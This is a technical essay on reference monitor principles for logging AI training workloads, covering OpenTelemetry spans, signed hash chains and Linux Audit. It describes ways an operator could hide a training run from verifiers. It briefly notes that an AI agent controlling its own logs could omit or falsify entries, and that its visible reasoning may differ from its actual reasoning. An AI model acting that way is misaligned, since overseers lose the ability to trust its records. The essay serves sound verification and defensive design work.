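# Reference monitor principles for judging where AI workloads are logged

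## The reference monitor, and what it asks of a log kept on the operator's own machines

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and allows only authorised attempts. James P. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three requirements: programs cannot bypass the mechanism, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. Security engineers have measured operating systems against these requirements ever since.

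The requirements also apply to the newer problem of checking limits on AI research. If governments or companies agree to restrict some kinds of research, somebody has to establish what ran on the accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that do most AI computation. The obvious record is a log on the machines themselves, but the operator, who runs those machines, is also bound by the rule and may prefer to leave some runs out. Some papers on verification call the operator the Prover. The verifier is the outside party that relies on the log to judge whether the operator kept the rule. Unlike a reference monitor, a log doesn't stop anything, but it needs the same three properties, which are harder to secure when the adversary runs the computer.

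### Anderson's three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the work of a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. Most of its machines at the time were closed, meaning that every user was cleared for the most secret material on the machine, and physical barriers, procedures and protected lines kept everyone else out. These measures don't stop an adversary who already has a legitimate account, whom Anderson called the malicious user. He can write programs and try to use them to subvert the operating system, on which all the other protection depends.

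Anderson described a defence by dividing the system into subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can use the system's resources, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can use, including data, programs, peripheral devices and main memory. Subjects can also be objects, because one program may be able to stop another. A table called the access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists how that subject may use that object. If the cell for a payroll program and a staff file contains only READ, the system checks that cell each time the program refers to the file, and allows reads but blocks writes. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the idea that something validates all references against the matrix, and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that does so. Later writers mostly use "reference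 monitor" for both.

His conditions for the mechanism were short:

- it "must be tamper proof";
- it "must always be invoked";
- it must be small, so that it is "subject to analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

The condition on invocation is now usually called complete mediation. In the second volume of the study, Anderson counted alteration by hand as well as by program as tampering, so the term also covers someone physically altering the machine.

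Anderson required the mechanism to be small enough to analyse because all of the system's security depends on it, so somebody has to establish that it works correctly in every case and that no program bypasses it. A mechanism too large to analyse might be perfect, but nobody could know, and Anderson saw no basis for certifying such a system. This matters even more between two parties that do not trust each other, because a sound mechanism that only its owner can vouch for gives the other party little assurance.

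He added that if the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, by choice or necessity, those programs "must be considered part of the security apparatus", and the conditions on tampering and size apply to them as well. For example, if a designer lets the backup program skip the checks because it has to copy everything, somebody must protect and verify that program too. The rule also gives a practical way to find out what a system's security depends on, which is to start with the mechanism itself and add whatever can run without being checked.

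Testing by attack cannot replace this analysis. The defence world already had "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to demonstrate their weaknesses, and Anderson noted that no known team had yet failed. He thought even a failure would prove little, because the result depends on the team's skill, and if the team finds nothing, the system's security remains unknown. Likewise, if a verifier hires experts to sneak a run past a logger and they fail, the verifier still doesn't know whether the logger is secure.

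### The HIS 635 under GCOS III

Anderson's worked example was the HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a form of reference monitoring called a bounds register. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains the general technique. A special register in the processor holds two numbers, the lowest memory address that the current program may use and the count of locations beyond it. Extra hardware in the path to memory compares every address with those numbers and blocks any access outside the program's own area. Only the supervisor, the operating system's central program, may change the register.

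The hardware bounds check was a good reference monitor for ordinary programs, because it was tiny and they could not avoid it. But when a program needed something it could not do itself, above all input and output, it called the GCOS III supervisor, which did the work on its behalf and was, in Anderson's words, "in effect an extension of that user". Most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, where the hardware suspended the bounds check. The check was therefore not always invoked, and a user who could not access a stretch of memory directly might get the supervisor to access it for him.

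The rule about exceptions implies that GCOS III itself is the reference validation mechanism, with the hardware register as one of its parts. Even if the design is defended on that basis, it fails the condition on size, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had also succeeded, which Anderson considered sufficient comment on its resistance to tampering. He added that a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

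In the second volume, Anderson traced the problem to the processors of the day, which had only two states. In user state, a program ran with the memory check on and could not use the sensitive instructions. In supervisor state, it had unrestricted access to memory and could run input and output and set the bounds registers. Even a service routine that needed none of the sensitive instructions had to enter supervisor state to read data in the caller's area. On most machines it also could not identify its caller, so it could not check whether the request was proper. As a result, every part of a large operating system had complete privilege, and a mistake in any part could expose the whole system. Software checks inside the supervisor would have helped, but they would have slowed the system considerably.

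Anderson's panel also estimated that someone familiar with a typical commercial system would need a month or less, and under $3,000, to find and exploit a flaw in it. If the manufacturer first repaired every known flaw, the estimate rose to about three months and $8,000. By comparison, repairing one large system after a successful penetration had recently taken more than 250 changes to the operating system and 10 to 15 person-years, including testing. The panel's estimates are judgements, not measurements, and the dollar amounts are dated, but the imbalance follows logically from the defender having to find every flaw when an attacker needs only one.

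A logger inside a modern operating system has much the same structure as the GCOS III supervisor. It runs with full privilege alongside a great deal of other fully privileged code. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, far more than the 300,000 instructions that were too many in 1972.

### Recording a compromise instead of preventing it

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper was a tutorial, best known for its list of eight design principles. Two of them correspond closely to Anderson's conditions. One of these, economy of mechanism, means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for it is especially relevant to loggers. An error that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, because people do not try such paths. Finding it requires line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only if the code is short. A logger's failure to record one kind of event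 is similarly hard to notice in normal use.

In their version, complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the check has to cover start-up, recovery after a failure, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also wanted designers to be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

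After the eight principles, they discussed two ideas from physical security that they thought fit computers only imperfectly. One is compromise recording, which uses a mechanism that reliably records a loss in place of a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but he has to damage the cabinet to do it, and the next person who comes for a file will notice. The computer version is a record of when someone last used each file. If that record is tamperproof and reaches the owner, it may help to uncover unauthorised use.

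Computer systems rarely relied on this approach because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, a break-in usually causes no physical damage, and logical damage, including any record of tampering stored in the system, "can be undone by a clever attacker". Their warning applies to a log on a hostile operator's machines. The filing cabinet records a break-in because the thief cannot unbend the metal and the owner comes back and looks. A log file on a disk that the operator controls has neither advantage.

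Cryptography has since supplied part of what was missing. A logger can now chain and sign its entries so that an intruder who breaks in today cannot alter yesterday's entries without leaving a trace, a property called forward authenticity. This provides tamper evidence, which means that alteration is possible but detectable. Tamper resistance is stronger and means that the adversary cannot alter or disable the mechanism or its records. Forward authenticity suits a company worried about outside intruders, because the log collects true entries in the period before a break-in. When the operator is the adversary, there may be no such period, because it controlled the machine from installation and can falsify or omit entries from the start.

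By the 1980s a log was a formal requirement for US government systems. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book after its cover, set out how the department would rate computer products. A first edition had come out in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*. The ratings ran from D, for products that failed, up through C and B to A. From class C2 upwards, a system had to keep an audit trail and protect it from modification, unauthorised access and destruction. The trail had to cover log-ins, file openings, program starts, deletions, and the actions of computer operators, system administrators and security officers. Each entry had to give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it had succeeded.

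This is close to what a verifier of AI workloads would want, because it requires log entries for the start of each program and for the administrators' own actions. But the Department of Defense also required that the administrator be able to choose which users to audit, because a complete record was expensive to keep and slow to analyse, and it put the procedures for maintaining the audit files in the administrator's manual. This was sensible in 1985, when the administrator and the people who would read the log served the same department. But an administrator who works for the operator could use the power to audit selectively to switch the log off, and Anderson's rule about exceptions then makes that administrator part of the security apparatus.

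The Orange Book introduced the term trusted computing base because many real systems could not satisfy Anderson's third condition but still had to be rated. The term covers all the parts of a system that support its security policy, which in a general-purpose computer may include the whole operating system. The Orange Book accepted that confidence falls as the amount of code grows. It put systems with security added afterwards in the lower classes, since only testing could support them and something so complex cannot be tested exhaustively. At class C2, where the audit trail first appears, evaluators had to test the security features and search for "obvious flaws" that would let someone reach the audit data. An operator with money, time and a motive would also look for less obvious flaws.

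### The requirements restated for a recorder

When a gatekeeper wrongly allows an access, the effects can prompt people to investigate, as when secret papers turn up somewhere or a balance is wrong. But if a recorder misses an event, its log is identical to that of a machine on which the event never happened, so a verifier with no other source cannot detect the omission.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, helps show how awkward this is. They advised designers to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a design usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains at once. If a design instead permits everything except a list of exclusions, a mistake lets in someone who should be kept out, and this may go unnoticed. A plain recorder is like the second design, because the event goes ahead whether or not an entry appears.

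A designer can fix this by letting a job start only once its log entry has reached a safe place. The recorder then becomes a gatekeeper that checks a single condition. But when logging fails, paid-for machines stand idle, which gives the operator a legitimate commercial reason to ask for an override. An override suspends the check, so Anderson's rule applies to it.

**Complete mediation**, for a log, means that every relevant event produces an entry and that there is no path around the logger. Someone has to define relevant events in terms the logger can observe. An agreement might cover training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model, while a logger deep inside a machine handles memory addresses and packets of data. Coverage also has to extend across the whole cluster, because the loggers record nothing about a server that does not have one. The logger must not lose entries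 either. If it drops them when its buffer fills up, the operator can hide an event in a flood of others. The reference monitor's requirement for foolproof identification of the source also applies to a log, since a rule may depend on who or what launched a run.

**Tamper resistance** now has to cover both the logger and the records. A gatekeeper has to be sound when it makes a decision, but a record has to stay sound until the verifier reads it, perhaps months later. In that time, the operator could delete or change entries, add false ones, cut off the end of the log or replace the whole file.

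Tamper evidence may be enough for some agreements. A verifier that finds a broken log knows that something is wrong, even if it cannot tell what ran. The value of knowing this depends on how the agreement treats gaps in the log. If the only consequence is a request for an explanation, an operator can easily hide a run by destroying the log. But if every gap counts as a violation, honest operators will be penalized too, because some servers in any large cluster crash every week and lose their unsent entries. Negotiators would have to agree on a tolerable number of gaps, and an operator would then know how many it could use to hide runs.

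**Verifiability** is the requirement that changes most in practice, though its wording changes least. In 1972 the Air Force owned the computers, set the security policy and certified the result. The verifier of an AI agreement is off-site and may belong to a rival company or state. It has to satisfy itself that the logger's design is sound and that the machines are really running that logger, not something that resembles it. Anderson included this second step, a demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model, but he could assume that the people doing it had free access to the system. The usual tool for checking remotely is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code a machine has loaded.

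The verifier then has to trust all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could make the log false or incomplete, which is the trusted computing base in a slightly adapted sense. All of it needs to be examined, and the operator will also want to examine the logger to be sure that it does not send out trade secrets or bring down a training run that costs millions. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism which serves everyone has to satisfy everyone, and that this is presumably harder than satisfying one or two. They also held that a design should not depend on secrecy, so that sceptical users can convince themselves that it is adequate. A small logger with published code is probably the only kind that two opposed parties could both accept.

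### What a hostile operator takes away

Anderson listed what his principles did not cover. They assume that the system positively identifies all its users at all times, and that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults. They also assume adequate physical security for the computer, its storage media and its terminals, and protected communications between the users and the system. These were fair assumptions for the Air Force, which owned the buildings and posted the guards, and well-understood techniques existed for most of the other assumptions.

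The machine's owner controls all of these protections. The owner also determines what counts as a violation, because Saltzer and Schroeder defined "unauthorized" as contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. On an operator's own cluster, that person is the operator. The operator already has the passwords and the keys to the room, and under this definition nothing it does to the log is unauthorized. But a verifier wants the mechanism to protect the log from the operator, the one party that the classical theory never treats as an intruder.

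How many of Anderson's assumptions hold depends on how much power the operator has. It helps to distinguish three levels, each of which includes the powers of the one before.

A **tenant** rents machines from a cloud company and has full control inside them, including root, the administrator account that can change almost anything an operating system does. The cloud company runs the host computers and the building, so if it is honest towards the verifier, physical security and sound hardware both remain in place. Of the three, the tenant is the closest to Anderson's malicious user, but it is much stronger because it has the supervisor's powers from the start, whereas the malicious user had an ordinary account and had to find a flaw to gain them.

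A **site operator** also controls the host and the building. It can change the software underneath the rented machine, open the case, replace parts, move cables, restart a server from another disk, or bring in servers the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier therefore can't rely on physical security. It can still hope that the chips left the factory as their maker designed them, and that the maker has kept its signing keys secret. A developer of advanced AI that builds its own data centres is a site operator, so this seems to be the case any serious agreement would have to plan for.

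A **supplier-backed operator** also has the hardware supplier's help. The supplier could sign altered firmware, vouch for a machine that is not what it is claimed to be, or build a hidden function into the chip. Anderson had a similar worry, that someone at the manufacturer might place trap doors, or hidden entrances, in the operating system. He pointed out that installations accepted updates and even whole new versions without question. There was no evidence that anyone had planted a trap door, but no technical obstacle prevented it. His panel wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a secure environment. For its interim systems, it recommended taking no further updates from the manufacturer once the application was finished.

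Neither piece of advice seems practical for a verifier. Only a handful of companies make modern accelerators, their designs are secret, and refusing all updates would leave any flaws that researchers found later unfixed. The supplier may also answer to the same government as the operator. A log on the machine is probably not enough by itself against an operator this strong.

The assumption about communications also weakens. Anderson warned that networked computers tended to accept each other's messages as valid on the questionable basis that the sender was reliable, so control of one machine could compromise the whole network. A large AI cluster usually sends its log entries to a central collector. If the collector cannot distinguish real loggers from imitations, the operator can leave the real loggers untouched and send the collector entries from somewhere else.

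### The layers of an AI server and a run to hide

A logger can sit at several levels of a server. The top level is the application, which includes the training program, the libraries it uses, and the scheduler that assigns jobs to servers. The next level is the operating system, whose central part, the kernel, starts programs, opens files and passes requests to devices. Many data centres run a hypervisor underneath, which divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep out the hypervisor and the people who run the host. The firmware, the software inside the hardware's chips, is lower still. It starts the server before any operating system is running, and includes the software of a small separate computer that staff use to manage the server remotely.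 The accelerators have their own firmware and memory, and exchange data with each other over fast links. Each layer can generally alter the ones above it, so a logger depends on the integrity of everything beneath it. Confidential virtual machines are intended to be an exception. Monitors outside the server, such as devices that copy network traffic, avoid much of this dependence but can observe less.

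An example makes these places easier to compare. A rule requires the operator to record every training run launched by AI research agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out experiments with little human direction. The operator has a cluster of 8,192 accelerators and wants to hide one such run, which uses 512 of them for 48 hours. That is a sixteenth of the cluster, or 24,576 accelerator-hours, and an outside account of the cluster's total work might or might not miss it. With eight accelerators per server, a common arrangement, the run occupies 64 of the 1,024 servers. The operator is happy to record the work on the other 960.

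The run leaves traces at most of the layers. An agent writes a configuration and submits a job. The scheduler reserves 64 servers. On each server, the kernel starts programs that open the training data and load work onto the accelerators. For two days the accelerators calculate and exchange intermediate results, and the programs periodically save a copy of the model to storage. Then the job ends and the servers return to the common pool. If nobody tampered with the logs, they would contain entries for nearly all of this, and the entries would agree. To hide the run, the operator has to remove or disguise every entry that the verifier would otherwise see, on all 64 servers, without contradicting the remaining logs.

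The operator can hide a run from the log in three broad ways, which match the requirements for a reference monitor fairly well. It can start the run by a route that the logger does not cover, which is a failure of complete mediation. It can disable the logger beforehand or remove or change the entries afterward, both of which are failures of tamper resistance. Or it can exploit a flaw that nobody found because the logger, or something underneath it, was too large to check, which is a failure of verifiability.

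Another possibility fits the scheme less well. The operator can record a run's technical details accurately but describe the run falsely, for example as one that a human researcher launched, or as inference, the everyday use of a finished model. The log then shows 512 busy accelerators for 48 hours and no violation. Saltzer and Schroeder's demand for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request is the closest the classical literature comes to an answer, but it is only a partial one. If an agent prepares everything and an employee presses the key, the machine records the source correctly, but the rule still misses the kind of run it was meant to catch. Logging at a different layer would not fix this, but better wording of the rule might, for instance by requiring the operator to record every training run above a certain size, whoever started it.

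Which of these ways are open depends on how much the operator controls. A tenant with root can rewrite what its own operating system logs, but it cannot remove a server from the cloud company's records. A site operator can do something simpler than interfering with the logger: withdraw the 64 servers for maintenance, start them from a different disk with no logger on it, do the run, and put them back two days later. Every logger in the cluster would have worked as designed throughout. Saltzer and Schroeder listed maintenance among the situations that complete mediation must cover. Under Anderson's rule about suspended checks, whatever ran on the 64 servers during those 48 hours counts as part of the security apparatus. Unless the verifier can inspect it, the verifier has a log of only 960 servers.

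## Logs written by the application

The application is the easiest place to keep a log, because the programmers who write an AI agent or a training script can make it record its own work. At points they choose, the code sends a logging library a description of the current step, such as a model prompt, a tool call, a job launch or a result. The library adds the time and some identifiers, holds the entries briefly in memory, and sends them in batches to a collector, a separate program that forwards them to storage. For popular AI libraries, developers can install an add-on that makes an entry whenever the program uses one of that library's functions, so they don't have to write every logging call by hand. Many companies already keep such logs to find faults and control costs, so an operator would often already have the records a verifier asked for.

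### A sample record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for these records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans from the same task share an identifier, and a span can point to the larger operation that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give standard names to eight kinds of operation, including a call to a model and the use of a tool.

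In the example of the hidden run, the agent would launch its job with a tool that passes requests to the scheduler. An honest record of that step might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Span name | `execute_tool submit_training_job` |
| Start and end | 09:05:00 to 09:05:02 |
| Parent span | `invoke_agent research-agent-7` |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
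| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `submit_training_job` |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_0412` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | servers: 64; accelerators: 512; hours: 48; hypothesis: "removing duplicate documents from the training data improves mathematics scores" |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | job 88213, queued |

The span covers only the launch and ends after two seconds, when the scheduler queues the job. For the next two days, the training program would have to log its own progress. Training is not one of the eight standard operations, so each developer logs it differently.

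The record also leaves out who launched the run, so a reader has to follow the link to the parent span, which describes the agent. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the application supplies the text of the agent's name and description. The rule in the example applies only to runs that agents launch, so the field that matters most is a label the operator chooses.

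OpenTelemetry records a tool call's arguments and result only if the developer turns this on. *LLM call examples* includes a tool that looks up the weather in Paris, and its record gives the tool's name and the call's identifier but not the city. A similar record of the job launch would show that the program submitted a training job, without its size, length or purpose. OpenTelemetry also leaves out prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. A verifier would therefore have to require operators to turn on settings that they have ordinary reasons to leave off.

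When content logging is on, the weather call appears in the output of the model that requested it, in the tool's own span, and in the input to the next model call, along with the tool's answer. All three records have the same identifier, so a careless edit to one would leave a mismatch, but the same application writes all three and could change them consistently.

The format may still change. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

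### Purpose and meaning

Only this layer explicitly records information like the hypothesis in the sample record. An operating system can record that a program started on 64 servers and opened certain files, but two runs with the same code and the same number of accelerators look much alike at that level, even if one tests a permitted idea and the other a banned one. The same applies to the agent's part in the run. If an agent read earlier results, thought of the experiment and wrote the configuration, the evidence is in its prompts, tool calls and outputs.

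Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format that captures more of this. It has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and the agent's reasoning, which is the text that some models produce before they act. A session can also carry a label such as "interactive", for work with a human in the loop, or "autonomous". A verifier could use both the reasoning and the label, but with some caution, since any statement of purpose at this layer is a claim by the programmer or the model. The label is optional and purely informative. Birkholz et al. warn that the visible reasoning might differ from the reasoning that actually led to an action, and that some model providers encrypt it, in which case an auditor depends on the provider's cooperation.

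### The application log against the three requirements

Application logs fail the principle of complete mediation first. Unlike the bounds register on the HIS 635, a logging library does not stand between a program and the resources it uses. A training script that never calls the library gets the same accelerators and runs just as fast. An employee could submit the job by hand using the agent's configuration, and the agent's log would have no launch entry. OpenTelemetry does not claim to cover everything. It encourages developers to add the tool calls that automatic logging misses, and it allows sampling, which keeps only some of the records. Incomplete logs are reasonable for finding faults, because a fault that matters usually happens more than once.

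The scheduler's log has better coverage. A job normally needs the scheduler to get its servers, so the scheduler records the job even if the script logs nothing. But an administrator can start programs on the servers without going through the scheduler, and the operator also installs and configures the scheduler itself.

Logs written by the application aren't tamper resistant, because the operator writes the application and can change it at any time. Even the tenant, the weakest of the three operators, can do this without root. Some ordinary features make tampering possible. OpenTelemetry, for example, lets developers install a function that can modify prompts and outputs before the library records them. A company might use it to remove customers' names, but the same function could change any other detail.

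The agent may also be able to interfere with the log. Birkholz and colleagues note that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Research agents write code and run commands, so an operator who doesn't keep the logger out of their reach could unknowingly hand over a false log.

Logs written by the application are also hard to verify. The logging library might be short enough to read, but it usually runs in the same process as the rest of the application, where other code can change its settings or its memory. Under Anderson's rule about unchecked programs, all of that code belongs to the security apparatus, so the trusted computing base includes the whole application and everything beneath it, from the operating system to the firmware. Research code also often changes daily, so by the time a verifier had examined one version, the operator would usually be running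 another.

### What a signed chain can prove

The strongest reply to these objections is to protect the records with cryptography, so that it matters less who stores them. Two Internet-Drafts from early 2026 take this approach. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They have no official standing and lapse after six months unless renewed. Birkholz and colleagues sign the record of a conversation as a whole, without linking its entries. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) describes an architecture that records automated decisions and links the entries in a hash chain.

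A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, its hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. Suppose the log of the example run has three entries:

1. The agent proposes the hypothesis about duplicate documents.
2. The agent submits a job for 512 accelerators and 48 hours.
3. The job ends and the program saves the model.

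Writing H for the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the entries, the logger calculates

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Each hash depends on the one before, so h₃ depends on all three entries and their order. The logger then signs h₃ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

If an intruder without the private key later changes 512 to 8 in the second entry, h₂ changes, so h₃ does too, and the signature no longer matches. The same happens if the intruder deletes or moves the second entry. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the key signed these entries in this order, and that nobody has changed them since. Removing entries from the end is harder to detect. If the logger had also signed h₂ at an earlier checkpoint, the first two entries would form a valid shorter chain, and a verifier would notice that the third was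 missing only if it had some reason to expect it.

An operator that holds the key can rewrite the second entry, recalculate h₂ and h₃ and sign again, and the new chain will pass every check. Forward authenticity doesn't help, because the operator had the key from the start. Kamimura's remedy is external anchoring, or regularly publishing through independent parties, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain, a hash that covers the whole log, perhaps every hour or every day. If the chain is rewritten after those parties receive h₃, it will no longer match the hash they hold.

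Anchoring protects only what the operator chose to write. The operator can put a human researcher's name in the second entry before calculating any hash, and the signature on that false entry will be valid. It can also leave the second entry out, so that the chain has two entries, numbered 1 and 2, with no gap between them. Or it can run the experiment with the logger switched off, which leaves the verifier with no chain to check.

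Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", that nobody can detect changes made before signing, and that the times in a record are only the signer's claims. Their format requires the logger to sign after the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, so if a conversation lasted the whole two-day run and had no checkpoints, its entries could be altered until the run ended. They also point out that a signer can disown a record by claiming that somebody stole the key, unless an independent party registered the record at the time. An operator could use this excuse to disown a true record that incriminates it.

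Even so, the first goal they list is to assure that a recording matches the conversation that occurred. A signature alone cannot do that. They intend the records to fit into attestation evidence about how the recording was made, so the assurance depends on the layers below the application.

### "Provably complete" in the VAP draft

Kamimura has a more ambitious goal, which is to produce audit trails that are "tamper-evident and provably complete". The draft distinguishes integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, which means that nobody has left any out. It lists operators who omit unfavourable records among the threats it addresses, so the claim is meant to hold against a hostile operator.

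The proof depends on a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, remains. A log service keeps the tree and publishes the root. It can then give two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree, and in a tree of a million records it needs only about 20 hashes. A consistency proof shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged, with new records only at the end. Kamimura adds sequential identifiers so that auditors can notice gaps.

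Neither proof can reveal a record that the operator never submitted to the log service, because the tree never contained it. The identifiers don't reveal the omission either, since the operator's software assigns them and can give the next number to the next entry it chooses to submit. One type of identifier that Kamimura suggests combines the time with random digits. These identifiers aren't consecutive, so a missing one leaves no visible gap.

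"Provably complete" is therefore true only in the narrower sense that nobody has removed a record since it was submitted. That guarantee is useful when the operator doesn't yet know which records will look bad. The draft's detailed example is algorithmic trading, where a firm has to log an order before it knows whether the order will lose money. The claim fails when the signer is an adversary who plans ahead, like the operator in the test case, who knows from the beginning which run it wants to hide.

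The VAP draft is modelled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Those logs are useful against dishonest issuers largely because major browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Kamimura mentions the browsers' role as an incentive for adoption and suggests that regulation such as the EU's AI Act might play a similar part. The comparison seems weak for hidden runs, because a browser checks each certificate at the moment of use, whereas a regulator can only penalise an unlogged run it discovers. A closer equivalent would be an accelerator that would not start a job without a receipt from the log, and no application can enforce that on its own operator. The draft allows for attestation of the software that produces the log but does not require it.

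Signed application records still commit the operator to a specific account of what ran. If a source outside the operator's control shows that 512 accelerators were busy for 48 hours, the operator has to point to an entry that explains that activity. Without one, the run is unaccounted for. If the entry is false, the verifier has a signed and dated statement to test against the other evidence.

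## Linux Audit

A logger in the operating system doesn't depend on the application's cooperation. A program can start another program, open a file or send data over a network only by making a request to the kernel, called a system call. The processor then switches from the program to the kernel, which does the work and returns a result. Linux Audit, the recorder built into Linux, logs at this point. Its kernel component creates the records, and auditd, a daemon (a program that runs permanently in the background), stores them.

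### From system call to disk

In the example of the hidden run, the scheduler's software on each of the 64 servers starts the training program with a system call named `execve`. An administrator who wants a record of every program start could load this rule:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k program-start`

The rule covers calls from 64-bit programs, and its last part is a label that makes the records easy to find later. One launch then goes through these steps:

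1. When the call begins, the kernel notes its details.
2. When the call ends, the kernel goes through its rules in order, and the first one that matches decides whether to make a record.
3. The kernel writes the record as text, with the time, the program, its process number, whether the call succeeded, and the ID with which the user originally logged in.
4. The kernel adds the record to a queue in its own memory.
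5. The daemon takes the record from the queue and writes it to a file that belongs to root.

The login ID stays the same when the user switches to another account, such as root, so it helps identify the source of a request. But if an agent works through a researcher's account, the record contains the researcher's ID.

The log also contains little about what the run did. Administrators usually record when a file is opened but not each read and write, because recording those would overwhelm the log. Most commands to the accelerators don't go through the system calls that Linux Audit records. For the hidden run, an accurate log would show that the same program started on 64 servers at about the same time and opened certain files. It would not show the hypothesis, but it would contradict an application log that had no such job.

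### Settings for a full queue and a fixed configuration

*auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the program that loads the rules, describes the settings that matter most to a verifier:

| Setting | Effect | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue limit | Maximum number of records waiting for the daemon | 64 |
| Waiting time | How long the kernel waits for space when the queue is full | 60 seconds |
| Failure mode | What the kernel does if it still cannot queue a record: drop it silently, drop it with a warning, or halt the machine | Warning |
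| Lost-record counter | Number of records the kernel has discarded because the queue overflowed | Starts at zero |
| Lock | Refuses all changes to the configuration until the next reboot | Off |

The default queue is short, and Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit* that bursts of activity can overrun it. A longer queue helps with short bursts, but any queue eventually fills if the kernel keeps producing records faster than the daemon can store them.

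Of the three failure modes, only halting comes close to complete mediation. According to Grubb in *audit_set_failure(3)*, it is meant to prevent anyone from using the machine once it has lost audit events. But if one of the 64 servers halts, the whole training run probably stops and has to restart from its last saved copy. Records still waiting in memory can also disappear in the crash, so even this mode can leave a small gap. Grubb (2013) pointed out in a mailing list reply, *What constitutes -f failure?*, that the setting applies only to the kernel and that a separate configuration file determines what happens when the daemon runs into an error. A verifier would have to check both the setting and the file.

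The counter records how many records were lost but not what they contained, and root can reset it. It also doesn't count events that no rule selected for recording. A support page by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a sample rules file in which one line turns off system call auditing. The sample status report below it shows auditing enabled and no lost records. A verifier therefore learns little from a count of zero without also knowing the rules.

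Once an administrator has locked the audit configuration, the kernel refuses and records any attempt to change it. A reboot ends the lock and is the normal way to change the configuration of a locked machine. Mirantis' *The auditd events cause ‘backlog limit exceeded’ messages*, a software vendor's support page, gives rebooting as the step that puts a longer queue into effect when the configuration is locked.

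### Coverage and loss under load

Every system call goes through the kernel, so in principle Linux Audit could record them all. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, configured it to do so and measured an overhead of up to 261% on memcached, an in-memory data cache. A 60-second test produced 2.2 GiB of logs. Administrators therefore record only selected calls. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven sets of rules for selecting them, taken from security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research, with 164 published demonstrations of attacks on the Linux kernel. The best set covered on average only 15.4% of the system calls in an attack. Five of the seven sets would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks, even though none of the attacks was designed to avoid the log.

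A verifier of AI workloads has an easier task, at least when looking for large runs. Program starts are infrequent, and a job on 64 servers needs many of them, so a short list of rules might be enough. The rules still have to cover every way of making a request. Some kernel interfaces let a program carry out many operations without a system call for each, and Linux Audit now has a separate rule list for these operations, which an administrator also has to fill in.

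Even with good rules, the kernel can lose records under load. *No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2027) measures this problem against the guarantees of a reference monitor. It studies the "super producer" threat, in which a program causes so many events that the recorder cannot keep up. The queue overflows, and anything else that happens on the machine at that time may leave no record. The attacker needs no special privileges and no knowledge of the recorder, and the extra activity looks harmless. In the paper's demonstration, the recorder lost nearly 100% of events while the attacker copied secret files and replaced a script, so an investigator reconstructing the attack from the log would have found neither action.

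Mao and colleagues traced the losses to the kernel's scheduler, which decides which program runs next on each processor core (it has nothing to do with the cluster's scheduler). Ordinary schedulers divide processor time fairly and give no special priority to the program that empties the queue. Their replacement, Venus, has four queues of programs waiting to run. Programs in the primary queue, including the one that stores the records, run when no other queue is due. Each of the other three queues has a minimum waiting time between turns, which limits how fast the programs in it can produce events. A small neural network assigns programs to queues based on how they have behaved and how full the recorder's buffer is. During training it receives a penalty equal to the share of events lost in the next cycle,

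r = −(events lost) / (all events),

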